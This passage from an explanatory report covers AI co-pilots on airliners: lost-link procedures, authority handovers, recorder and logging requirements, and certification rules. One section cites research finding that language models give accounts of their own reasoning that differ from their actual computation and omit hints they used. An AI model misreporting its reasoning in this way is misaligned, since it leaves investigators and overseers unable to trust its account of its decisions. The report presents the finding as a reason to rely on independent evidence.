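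2. **Altitude.** On each part of the route, the crew flies the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for that part, and any that the controller said to expect.
3. **Timing.** If the clearance ends where an approach begins, the crew starts down as close as possible to the time the controller gave for further clearance. Without such a time, it uses the estimated arrival time from the flight plan.

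Suppose the last assigned altitude is 12,000 feet and the controller has told the crew to expect 16,000 feet after a point called B.

| Part of the route | Assigned | Minimum | Expected | Altitude to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mountains | 12,000 | 9,000 | None yet | 12,000 |
| Over the mountains | 12,000 | 14,000 | None yet | 14,000 |
| After B | 12,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |

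Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention sets a different, international rule. A crew flying in cloud and under radar or similar surveillance keeps its last assigned speed and level, or the minimum altitude if that is higher, for seven minutes, then follows the filed flight plan. Without surveillance, the period is 20 minutes from a missed position report. Countries can publish their own variations.

The difference could put an aircraft at the wrong level. Suppose a crew has filed for 36,000 feet but was last cleared to 24,000. Under the international rule, the crew climbs to 36,000 after the seven minutes. Under the American rule, it stays at 24,000 unless a controller told it to expect a higher level. An AI therefore has to know which country's rules apply where the aircraft is.

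The AI also needs details that crews often keep only in notes or memory, such as an altitude to expect later or the purpose of a heading. A system that listens to the radio could store each detail with the time it arrived. It should save a clearance as valid only after a pilot has read it back without correction from the controller. Otherwise, a mistake in the stored copy could go unnoticed until the radio failed.

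Deciding whether the crew can continue by sight is harder to automate because it requires judging the cloud ahead as well as the current view, so the AI should ask the pilots. The captain can also depart from the rule in an emergency. If the crew is conscious, the AI can probably help most by calculating the route, altitude and timing and showing which clearance each one came from.

### Command links and timeouts

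A dispatcher's data link usually carries advice, so a captain who loses it can continue the flight. The loss matters more if someone on the ground is using the link to help a lone pilot or can use it to send commands to the AI.

Each end of a command link usually sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals and treats the link as lost when several in a row fail to arrive from the other end. Suppose the aircraft expects one heartbeat a second. If 1% go missing at random, three misses in a row will occur about once in 280 hours. If 10% go missing, they will occur about every 18 minutes. Waiting for ten misses nearly eliminates these false alarms, but the AI then takes ten seconds to notice a real failure.

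Real losses also come in groups, for example when a turning aircraft's wing blocks the antenna. Designers therefore need to measure how long these gaps last on actual routes. The AI could warn the crew after three seconds and declare the link lost after ten.

The operator of an uncrewed aircraft programs what it should do if it loses its link, such as continuing to a certain point, circling there for a set time and then landing at a chosen airport. In the United States, the aircraft can transmit code 7400 to show that it has lost its link. Controllers can't instruct it, so they move other traffic out of its expected path. A mediocre plan that controllers know in advance is safer for that traffic than a better one the aircraft works out alone. The operator also has to update the plan whenever a controller changes the route, or the aircraft may return to a path that is no longer clear.

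Sakakeeny and colleagues start from an arrangement in which the aircraft relays the remote pilot's conversation with controllers, so losing the link to the aircraft can also cut the pilot off from air traffic control. They suggest a direct channel between the remote pilot and controllers. They leave open how much automation the aircraft needs to stay safe after a lost link, and which procedures the people involved should follow.

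A lost link is much easier to handle with a conscious pilot aboard. The pilot can talk to controllers and change the plan, so the aircraft doesn't need to follow lost-link behaviour meant for an empty cockpit. But if the only pilot aboard stops responding while the link is down, the flight needs the same kind of plan as an uncrewed one.

### NASA's experiments with ground support

NASA has used simulators to test how a person on the ground could help a lone airline pilot. Lachter and colleagues describe two of these experiments in papers from 2014, both titled *Toward Single Pilot Operations*. In one experiment, two-pilot crews flew together and also in separate rooms, where they could talk but not see each other. They could do the job apart but preferred sitting together, and when separated, they sometimes lost track of what each other was doing.

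In the other experiment, the ground member used a prototype workstation, and support was compared with and without tools for working together, such as shared displays. Crews managed the difficult scenarios but preferred an ordinary two-pilot cockpit.

Both experiments tested cooperation over a working communication link. Shared displays can partly make up for not seeing a colleague's hands, but they depend on the same link, so if it failed, a lone pilot would lose contact with the colleague and the shared display at the same time. The aircraft should therefore keep its own copy of the task list, showing which tasks the crew member on the ground had finished and which were still open, though whether this support could replace a second pilot is a separate question.

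### Reconnecting

When a command link returns, messages sent before the failure may arrive late, and the ground station's picture of the flight is out of date. A safe reconnection has five steps:

1. **Authenticate.** Each end proves its identity cryptographically. It answers a new random challenge, so an attacker can't succeed by replaying a recorded reply.
2. **Compare states.** The two ends compare position, route, configuration and task assignments. The ground station updates its picture from the aircraft, and both report any conflict that remains.
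3. **Reject old commands.** As when it resumes a task, the AI discards expired and superseded commands.
4. **Establish one holder of authority.** Each time authority changes hands, the aircraft raises a counter by one. The AI obeys only commands that carry the current number.
5. **Restore functions.** Monitoring comes back first, then advice. Permission to send commands returns last, once the link has been steady for a while and the pilot agrees.

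The counter prevents two people from commanding the AI at once only if the ground station stops sending commands before the aircraft gives authority to the captain. If the aircraft did so after 10 seconds but the ground station kept sending commands for 20, the captain and the ground operator would both believe they were in charge. The ground station also needs replies to its heartbeats, because a link can fail in only one direction.

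In the timeline below, the first officer of the example airliner is resting, and the captain has let a pilot on the ground manage the route through the AI. The times and numbers are illustrative.

| Minutes and seconds | Event | Holder of route authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The ground pilot sends "fly direct to point A" with number 14. The link fails before the command arrives. | Ground pilot |
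| 0:03 | The AI displays "Ground link weak". | Ground pilot |
| 0:05 | The ground station stops sending commands. | Nobody is sending commands |
| 0:10 | The AI tells the captain that the link is lost and stays on the existing route. The number becomes 15. | Captain |
| 4:00 | A controller gives a new route around a storm near A. The captain accepts it and the AI loads it. | Captain |
| 9:00 | The link returns, and both ends authenticate. | Captain |
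| 9:05 | The old command arrives. The AI rejects it because it carries number 14 and expired after 30 seconds. | Captain |
| 9:20 | The ground station receives the new route and resumes monitoring. | Captain |
| 10:20 | The captain hands the route back. The number becomes 16. | Ground pilot |

Without the number or the expiry time, the AI could have turned the aircraft towards the storm nine minutes after the ground pilot sent the command. The captain might have noticed the turn, but would have had no reason to expect it.

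### Should losing contact change the AI's authority?

The main argument for widening the AI's authority when contact fails is that someone or something has to land the aircraft. Sakakeeny and colleagues write that an uncrewed aircraft without its link must be able to operate safely by itself. The same reasoning applies to Autoland, which is used when a crew can't respond.

Arguably, the AI's authority should narrow when communication is lost, because the loss removes a check on the AI and its mistakes may last longer. The AI may even have caused the failure. If losing contact gave the AI more authority, a fault such as a broken microphone would increase its power, and an attacker could take authority from people by jamming the link.

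Leaving the AI's authority unchanged when communication is lost helps because the crew and controllers have already planned around its existing limits. A new division of authority is hardest to explain when they can't talk to one another.

These arguments apply to different situations. The most important factor is whether anyone who can still command the aircraft is awake and able to reach the controls.

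| What has failed | Who can still command the aircraft | Change in the AI's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Speech between crew and AI | The pilots, by hand or button | Narrower, because spoken consent no longer counts |
| Radio to air traffic control | The pilots | None |
| Ground link, with a pilot responding | The pilot aboard | None, because the ground's authority passes to the pilot |
| Ground link, with no pilot responding | Nobody | Wider, but only to carry out a fixed emergency plan |

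In the last case, the AI may fly and land the aircraft without permission, but it should have less freedom in how it does so. It should choose the airport by rules that its designers have tested and announce its choice to controllers.

Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, can leave a pilot awake enough to press "cancel" but too confused to fly. If the AI accepts any button press as proof that the pilot is fit to command, that pilot could cancel the descent that would have restored clear thinking. When cabin pressure is dangerously low, the AI could require a more deliberate response before it accepts a cancellation, such as entering a number shown on the screen. This would delay a healthy pilot by a few seconds, so the autopilot disconnect on the controls should still work immediately. A confused pilot could press the disconnect too, and no timeout or prompt removes this risk completely.

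## Recording what the crew and the AI did

If a pilot short of oxygen cancels the AI's emergency descent, the aircraft levels off, just as it might after a software fault. Investigators can easily tell the two causes apart only if an onboard recorder stored the pilot's button press. Airliners already record a lot about the aircraft's movement and the pilots' speech, but engineers designed those recorders for cockpits without an AI that suggests actions.

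### What the two recorders capture

Large airliners carry two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores data such as altitude, airspeed, control positions, engine thrust and autopilot mode. Section 121.344 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists 88 parameters for turbine-powered airliners built after August 2002, and the recorder must keep the last 25 hours.

The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, the crew's conversations and other sounds in the cockpit. Investigators can work out engine speed from the noise and the timing of some actions from clicks. US rules used to require only the last two hours of sound, but the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises this to 25 hours for airliners built on or after 16 May 2025, with later dates for smaller aircraft. A 2024 law requires airlines to fit 25-hour recorders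 to their existing airliners by May 2030. Europe has required 25-hour recorders on new aircraft above 27,000 kg since 2021.

The change follows a series of investigations that lacked evidence because recordings had been overwritten. In July 2017, an Air Canada A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio from the approach, so investigators had no direct evidence of how the crew made its decisions. The NTSB listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018 and had counted at least 14 more by January 2024.

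An AI co-pilot creates gaps in the record that longer recordings don't fill. The flight data recorder may store a crosswind of 18 knots when the AI was using an older reading of 14. A proposal shown on a screen makes no sound, and if the captain rejects it, the flight path doesn't change. The voice recorder might pick up the click of a button, but it wouldn't show which button was pressed or what was on the screen.

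### Three uses for the data

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data:

- **The airline's safety monitoring.** The airline checks how safely its crews use the AI, for example through flight data monitoring, which collects measurements from routine flights. EASA recently amended its guidance on these programmes, as EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) describes.
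- **The designer's continuing assessment.** The company that designed the AI looks for unexpected behaviour in service, and for signs that real conditions have drifted away from those it assumed.
- **Accident investigation.** Official investigators reconstruct the events that led to an accident or serious incident.

Only accident investigation needs a crash-protected recorder. An airline looking for trends needs months of data from many flights, while an investigator needs every detail of one flight's last few minutes. EASA allows a single recording system to serve more than one use and doesn't require the AI to do the recording. A dedicated recorder can keep working when the AI fails, and EASA says sending the data to one is often preferable.

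### Objective EXP-09

In objective EXP-09, EASA asks the designer to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed after a flight to explain the AI's behaviour and its interactions with the user. EASA lists five "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways it expects designers to meet the objective.

| Means | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| EXP-09-1 | Recording starts automatically by the time the AI begins operating, and stops automatically no earlier than the AI does |
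| EXP-09-2 | For monitoring, enough data to detect a deviation from expected behaviour, establish its time and severity, put inputs and outputs in order, and follow trends |
| EXP-09-3 | For monitoring, timely and complete access, with tools that convert the data into a form people can analyse |
| EXP-09-4 | For investigations, enough data to put inputs and outputs in order, find unexpected behaviour, and identify when communication or cooperation with the user was degraded |
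| EXP-09-5 | For investigations, a crashworthy memory on board that keeps data for long periods without power, with means to find it, read it even if damaged, and decode it |

If the recording stops automatically when the AI's computer crashes, it misses the crew's response to the failure. EXP-09-1 allows recording to continue after the AI stops, so a designer can keep the recording running until the engines shut down.

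Evidence that cooperation between the crew and the AI has degraded is the hardest to collect. The AI's inputs and outputs might show that the captain ignored a warning, but not that the captain was answering a controller at the time. EASA therefore accepts that designers may have to record the user's conversations with other people, or actions at the workstation, "for instance, by means of images".

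A related objective, EXP-08, lists the results of domain and confidence monitoring among the data to record, but it refers only to EXP-09-2, the means for routine monitoring. Read literally, it would let a designer keep the AI's confidence values in ordinary memory that a crash could destroy. EXP-09-4 is broad enough to include those values where they help to explain an accident, but naming them there too would be safer.

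A memory chip can also survive a crash but be useless because nobody can decode its data. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit raised a similar problem with ordinary flight data recorders in *Safety Recommendation IRLD2025006* (2025). EASA replied in January 2026 that the problem was already well known and that its 2019 proposal aimed to ensure raw recorder data could be converted into flight parameters. An AI's log will be harder to decode than a list of altitudes, so the designer should give investigators the decoding tools before the system enters service.

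### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. It doesn't apply directly to an airliner's AI co-pilot, so an airline's duties will come from aviation rules. Article 108 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, amends the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, including Article 12, when it makes certain aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components.

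EASA drafted Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in response to that part of the Act, according to EASA's page on the proposal. EASA still presented it as a proposal in September 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect it to existing aviation rules. To reflect Article 12, the final rules will need some equivalent of EXP-09. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on 120magl, a blog for drone operators, links Article 12 to a proposed specification on documenting compliance. A rule that covered only documentation would fall short of EXP-09, because design documents cannot replace a record of each flight.

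European standards bodies are also drafting a standard for AI logs, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which went out for comment in May 2026. It isn't specific to aviation and could still change, but two of its ideas are useful in a cockpit. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur, such as a reply the pilot never gives. Where harm would be irreversible, it also requires logs to last until someone can identify the harm and its source. A memory that overwrites itself after 25 hours might not meet that requirement if an incident came to light a week later, unless the airline had already copied the data.

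### A minimal log entry

A log for the example airliner could use these fields:

| Field | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Time | The time on a clock shared with both flight recorders |
| Allocation pattern | Which tasks belong to whom |
| Holder of control | Who is actually flying |
| Inputs | The values the AI used, with their source and age |
| Output | The AI's command or proposal, or "none" |
| Confidence | The AI's estimate of how likely the output is to be right |
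| Domain status | Whether the function is inside its operational design domain |
| Message to crew | The exact words, and the screen or loudspeaker that delivered them |
| Crew response | Acceptance, rejection, another action or no reply |
| Versions | The software and the trained model in use |

The log needs separate fields for the allocation pattern and for who holds control, because the two can differ. If a pilot grabs the stick while the pattern still assigns the approach to the AI, that mismatch may be the most important fact in the log.

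The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) want investigators to be able to reconstruct what a person was shown "without bias from the learning model". Their position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, doesn't specify how. One way is to record messages from the computer that drives the display, because the AI's own account could include a warning that never appeared on the screen.

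Storage limits how much of the AI's input a recorder can keep. At 10 entries a second and 500 bytes an entry, a 25-hour log takes up 450 megabytes. A camera feeding the AI 5 megabytes a second would produce 450 gigabytes in the same time. A designer might keep every log entry for 25 hours but full images only for the last half hour, plus a few seconds around each warning.

### A disputed descent

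Suppose the airliner's AI also monitors the radio and can make proposals. It is flying an approach, and the controller has told the crew to stay at 3,000 feet. The aircraft sinks more than 200 feet below that, then climbs back. Afterwards, the captain says the AI must have started the descent, because it had been proposing one. The first officer remembers only having taken over because of the wind.

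In pattern A, the AI flies the approach. In pattern B, the first officer flies and the AI monitors the altitude. The domain column gives the function the AI is performing. The table omits the software and model versions, which are the same for all ten entries.

| Time | Pattern | Flying | Input | AI output | Confidence | In domain | Message to crew | Crew response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
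| 14:02:10 | A | AI | Altitude 3,000, assigned 3,000 | Hold 3,000 | 0.98 | Yes | None | None needed |
| 14:02:31 | A | AI | Radio call, transcribed as "descend two thousand" | Propose 2,000 | 0.62 | Yes | Captain's screen: "Descend to 2,000?" | Awaited |
| 14:02:36 | A | AI | Captain's reject button | Hold 3,000 | 0.98 | Yes | Captain's screen: "Holding 3,000" | Rejected |
| 14:02:50 | A | AI | Crosswind 16, limit 15 | Request handover | 0.95 | No | Spoken: "Crosswind 16, limit 15" | Awaited |
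| 14:02:54 | B | First officer | "I have control", hand on stick | Release controls | 0.97 | No | Spoken: "You have control" | First officer takes over |
| 14:03:02 | B | First officer | Stick moves nose down at 3,000 | None | – | Yes | None | None needed |
| 14:03:10 | B | First officer | Altitude 2,910, assigned 3,000 | Altitude alert | 0.99 | Yes | Spoken: "Altitude" | Awaited |
| 14:03:15 | B | First officer | No reply or correction for 5 seconds | Repeat alert | 0.99 | Yes | Spoken: "Assigned 3,000" | No reply |
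| 14:03:20 | B | First officer | Stick moves nose up at 2,790 | None | – | Yes | None | First officer corrects |
| 14:03:55 | B | First officer | Altitude 3,000 | End alert | 0.99 | Yes | None | None needed |

The AI proposed a descent, but the captain rejected it and the AI stayed at 3,000 feet. The descent began with a nose-down movement of the stick eight seconds after the first officer took over. An ordinary flight data recorder would also show that movement, but only the log shows the AI's proposal, the reason for it, the captain's rejection, and that both messages appeared on the captain's screen alone.

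The voice recorder also captures the controller's actual words. If they were "expect two thousand in three miles", the AI's transcription was wrong. The first officer may have misheard the call in the same way, or glanced across at the proposal without seeing the captain reject it. The log can't show whether either happened, but investigators can use it to work out what to ask.

Their conclusion depends on the shared clock. If the clock used to timestamp the stick readings were ten seconds behind, the nose-down movement would appear at 14:02:52, two seconds before the handover. It would then look as if the first officer had pushed against the AI while it was still flying.

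### Why a replay may not match the flight

An investigator might rerun the same software on the recorded inputs to see whether it makes the same decision. This fails if the log contains a value the AI read from a camera image but not the image itself. It can also fail if the software chose randomly among likely outputs and nobody recorded the starting number, or seed, for those choices.

Rounding can change the result even without random choices. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer, 1,004, back to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Processors that split a long sum among themselves may add its parts in a different order from one run to the next. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word, and then the text that follows.

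Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the same prompt to a large language model 1,000 times with random choice switched off and received 80 different answers, mainly because the server grouped requests differently as its workload changed. When they rewrote the calculations so that grouping did not affect the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. A computer that serves only one cockpit avoids much of this problem, but designers would still have to build for repeatability and test it on the aircraft's hardware.

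A replay of a whole flight can also diverge from the original. If the replayed AI turns left where the original turned right, the remaining recorded inputs no longer match its flight path. The log therefore has to store the AI's original outputs, and investigators can use replays to test possible explanations.

### A generated explanation is not a record of the cause

Investigators could also ask a language model why it proposed 2,000 feet. The model might generate a plausible answer, such as that the controller had cleared the descent, but it generates this answer like any other text, without retrieving a stored record of the calculation behind the proposal.

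In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the models used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better, but investigators would still need independent evidence before relying on a model's account of itself.

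The log should still keep any explanation the AI gave during the flight, in the "message to crew" field, because the explanation may have influenced the captain. An explanation generated after the flight belongs in the investigators' notes, with the prompt that produced it.

### Privacy and the case for images

Pilots have long worried about who will use recordings of their work. Thirty-seven commenters raised privacy concerns when the FAA proposed 25-hour voice recording. They feared leaks, discipline, prosecution and scrutiny of earlier flights unrelated to an incident. Some warned that pilots would speak less freely to each other, which would weaken the teamwork that keeps flights safe.

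The FAA replied that its rules prohibit it from using the recordings for civil penalties or action against a pilot's certificate. It also said that it has no authority over what an airline does with its own recordings. This leaves much of the objection unanswered, since many pilots worry about how their employer will use them.

An AI's log could make the problem worse because, unlike a voice recorder, it counts how often each captain rejects the AI's proposals, and an airline could rank captains by that count. A captain who knew this might accept a doubtful proposal to avoid having to explain a refusal, and the crew would lose a check on the AI. Airlines should therefore study refusals across many crews without names attached.

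ECA and IFALPA say pilots consent to flight data monitoring on the basis that it serves only safety and remains confidential. They want separate collective consent before anyone uses the data to train AI, and compensation if the data has commercial value. They are especially wary of eye tracking, heart-rate monitoring and brain recordings, which they call "deeply personal". They want participation in these to be voluntary, which would be hard to reconcile with an AI that needs such sensors to work.

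Investigators still have a strong case for images. The NTSB has recommended crash-protected cockpit image recorders since 2000. A camera could show a pilot reaching for the wrong lever and stopping, or a screen that had gone blank while its computer was still sending messages. A good log would reduce the need for images because it stores button presses and the content of the displays, but it would miss gestures and physical faults. A camera pointed at the instruments and controls, with the pilots' faces out of view, would capture most of what the log misses and intrude less on privacy.

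Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for accident investigation, makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and excludes assigning blame or liability. It protects cockpit voice and image recordings from other uses unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to present and future investigations. Countries apply the Annex through their own laws, and one US pilots' union told the FAA that some countries use voice recordings in criminal cases despite it.

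Technology can also undermine the legal protection of cockpit voice recordings. US law bars their public release, but FLYING reported that the NTSB found people using AI to rebuild the sound from images of sound spectra in its published files, including material from the investigation into the 2025 crash of UPS Flight 2976. The NTSB temporarily took its online files down.

An AI's log would mix technical data with transcripts of what the pilots said. The EU's accident investigation law, Regulation 996/2010, protects voice and image recordings more strongly than flight data, which airlines may also use for maintenance and airworthiness. Designers could therefore store the crew's words, and any physiological measurements, in a separate encrypted part of the log that only official investigators can open. The airline and the designer would still receive the AI's inputs, outputs and versions,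 which they need to find faults.

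## What existing certification rules require

A company that wants to put an AI co-pilot on an airliner today must certify it under rules written for conventional equipment. In the United States, the rules for large aeroplanes are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. EASA's equivalent, CS-25, mostly uses the same section numbers, and the FAA and EASA have kept the texts close so that applicants can use largely the same evidence for both.

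### Three separate approvals

Type certification is the approval of an aircraft design. The manufacturer shows that it meets every applicable rule, and the aviation authority then issues a type certificate. A company that adds a system to an existing type usually applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change.

Flying an aircraft or carrying passengers in it requires approvals beyond the type certificate. Pilots need a licence and, for an airliner, a type rating on that model. An airline needs its own operating certificate, with approved procedures and training. The FAA divides responsibility the same way. The designer is responsible for a system that is safe given the expected pilot performance, the pilot for conducting each flight safely, and the airline for supporting the pilot.

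An AI co-pilot depends on all three approvals. For example, if its designer assumes that a pilot will take over within eight seconds of an alert, certification engineers may accept that figure, but the airline has to train its pilots to meet it.

If the existing rules don't adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA can write special conditions for that one design. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that revised several sections of Part 25, incorporated special conditions that the FAA had been applying for 20 to 40 years. Special conditions are a likely route for the first machine-learned system, since the rules written for AI are still proposals.

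### Usable controls and manageable errors

Section 25.1302 covers equipment that the crew uses from their seats. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, the rule is meant to reduce crew errors caused by the design and to help pilots detect and manage the errors they still make. The FAA wrote its compliance guidance, *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), to match EASA's.

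The eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way wherever its behaviour matters to the operation. The equipment must let pilots intervene in a way that suits the task and, when safety depends on it, know the effects of their actions. As far as practicable, it must also let them manage errors that the designer can reasonably expect, except errors of manual flying skill, recklessness or malice.

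Section 25.1302 doesn't prohibit a system from changing its own share of the work, but it makes some designs hard to approve. An AI that takes over the radios whenever a hidden workload estimate passes a set threshold would be difficult for a pilot to predict. An AI that proposes the change and waits for the pilot's answer would be easier to approve, but the pilot would still need a way to reverse a change accepted by mistake.

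### Alerts and autopilots

Section 25.1322 sorts alerts by urgency. A warning requires the crew to notice and respond immediately. A caution requires them to notice immediately and respond later, while an advisory requires them to notice and may require them to respond later. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The design must also minimise false and nuisance alerts.

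If the AI hands back the controls during an approach, a pilot has to act at once, so the message would be a warning, and a line on a screen would not be enough. An offer to tune a radio would be an advisory at most. If a workload detector is wrong three times out of four, sending its output to the crew as alerts would be hard to reconcile with the rule.

Section 25.1329 covers flight guidance systems, which include the autopilot and autothrust. An AI that flies an approach would almost certainly fall under it. The main requirements for the autopilot are these:

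- Each pilot has a quick-disconnect control on the control wheel or its equivalent.
- Engaging the system, or switching its mode or sensor, causes no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. The same limit applies to disengagement in normal conditions, with a larger disturbance allowed in rare or abnormal ones.
- A pilot who pushes against the autopilot does not create a hazard by doing so.
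- When the autopilot disengages, both pilots receive a distinct warning that they can see and hear.
- The display shows the current mode, any mode waiting to engage and any automatic change of mode.

Under the rule, the position of a selector switch is also not an acceptable way to indicate the mode. A control like the Black Hawk's crew switch could therefore select an allocation on an airliner, but the crew would need a separate display of the active mode. The rule allows an autopilot to disengage by itself, so an AI could do the same if it warned both pilots and left the aircraft close to its existing flight path.

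### The smallest crew that can cope

Section 25.1523 requires the manufacturer to establish a minimum crew sufficient for safe operation, considering each member's workload and access to the controls. Appendix D to Part 25 lists six functions to examine: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It also lists ten workload factors, including the effort of diagnosing malfunctions, the chance that one emergency will lead to another, and the incapacitation of a pilot where the operating rules require at least two.

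An AI that changes its share of the work makes this assessment harder because the crew's workload varies with how much the AI is doing. Workload is probably highest when the AI returns all its tasks at once, perhaps because its computer has restarted during an engine failure. The minimum crew must be able to cope at that moment, even if the AI keeps their workload low for the rest of the flight. Operating rules separately set how many pilots an airline must carry.

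### How severity sets the target

Section 25.1309 applies to nearly every system on the aircraft and requires that failures with worse effects be less likely. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what could go wrong with each function and classify the effects by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the revised rule, gives the allowable probability for each class. The examples below are illustrative, and the software levels come from the industry standard DO-178C.

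| Severity | Example for an AI co-pilot | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | It stops tuning the radios in cruise | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | It returns several tasks at once on a busy approach | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | It overloads the crew so badly that they can't be relied on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | It dives near the ground, too late for a pilot to recover | 1 in a billion | A |

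The FAA doesn't require a calculation for minor failures. For more severe failures, the calculated probability is an average over all the hours that aircraft of the type are expected to fly. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, the FAA can still accept a calculated value of up to three times the limit.

The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition comes from accident history. Serious accidents once occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate among them.

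The FAA prohibits any single failure from having a catastrophic effect, however unlikely the failure is. It treats several failures as one unless they can be shown to be independent. Two copies of the same trained model would probably misread an unusual runway in the same way, so a second copy would provide little protection against that error.

The rules set separate limits for hidden failures. Suppose the AI's crosswind alert can fail without anyone noticing, and the AI would lose control if it then flew in a crosswind beyond its limit. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the alert has already failed, the aircraft must meet such a crosswind no more than once in a million hours, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 is one in a billion. A self-test before every flight would shorten how long a failed alert could stay hidden.

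### Assurance in place of exhaustive tests

Failure probabilities work well for parts that wear out or break, but software fails because somebody wrote a wrong requirement or made a mistake in the code, and that error is present from the first flight. Engineers once found such errors by testing a system completely. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems with too many states to test, so it looks at how rigorously the developers worked, an approach it calls development assurance.

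Three industry documents divide up this work:

- **ARP4754B** covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. It uses the hazard classes to assign each function an assurance level from A to E, and governs how engineers write and check requirements.
- **ARP4761A** describes the safety assessment itself, including methods such as fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that lead to a given accident.
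- **DO-178C** covers software. It sets 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D, and more of the checking at higher levels has to come from someone other than the developer.

Under DO-178C, an assurance level indicates how demanding the software's development process was, not how often the software fails. Even Level A, the most demanding level, does not imply a failure rate below one in a billion hours. Learned components fit awkwardly into this scheme because they have a measurable error rate even when nothing is broken. If a model misreads one runway image in 10,000, it is working as its developers built it, and neither the failure calculation nor the assurance level accounts for the error.

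### Why testing alone cannot show one in a billion

An obvious alternative is to fly the AI until its record speaks for itself. If dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of flying T hours without one is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the developer needs a clean record so long that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

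e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T, the required failure-free operating time, is about three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate that many hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the model would, strictly speaking, restart the count, because the earlier hours belong to a different model.

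The same formula gives 30 million hours for a hazardous failure and 300,000 for a major one. A large test programme or a fleet already in service could accumulate 300,000 hours, so testing can support the less critical uses of an AI co-pilot.

Simulation is faster. Ten thousand simulations, each running at 100 times normal speed, would complete three billion hours in 125 days. But the result would apply only to the conditions the simulator reproduces, in the proportions its designers chose. If it left out the glare of a low sun on a wet runway, three billion hours without a failure would provide no evidence about that case.

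### Tracing code to requirements

DO-178C relies heavily on traceability. Suppose the AI must reject an approach if the crosswind exceeds 15 knots. Developers break this requirement into more detailed ones, such as reading the wind sensor, checking that the value is valid and comparing it with 15. Each line of code must trace back to one of these detailed requirements, and each requirement must trace forward to code and to a test. An untraceable line of code is suspect because it may do something nobody asked for.

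Developers can write and test a requirement to recognise a runway in a camera image, but they can't break it down into detailed requirements for the trained model. The model may contain millions of numerical weights, and developers can't point to a requirement that explains why one of them is 0.031 instead of 0.029. The requirement is connected to the model's behaviour through the training images, which DO-178C doesn't treat as part of the design.

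Another check, structural coverage, also loses much of its value for neural networks. At the higher levels, developers must show that their tests have exercised the code, including its decisions at Levels A and B. This is useful for conventional software, where an untested branch may contain an error. But the code that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a few images may exercise nearly all of it without showing how the model responds to fog.

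The problems EASA lists for machine learning include how to adapt assurance methods, ensure the quality of training data and prevent unintended behaviour. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, manufacturers will probably start with narrow applications that engineers can verify thoroughly. Traceability still works for the conventional software around a model, including the code that checks the wind limit.

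### The Boeing 737 MAX

The rules also depend on assumptions about people, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed what can happen when those assumptions are wrong. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed its handling at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

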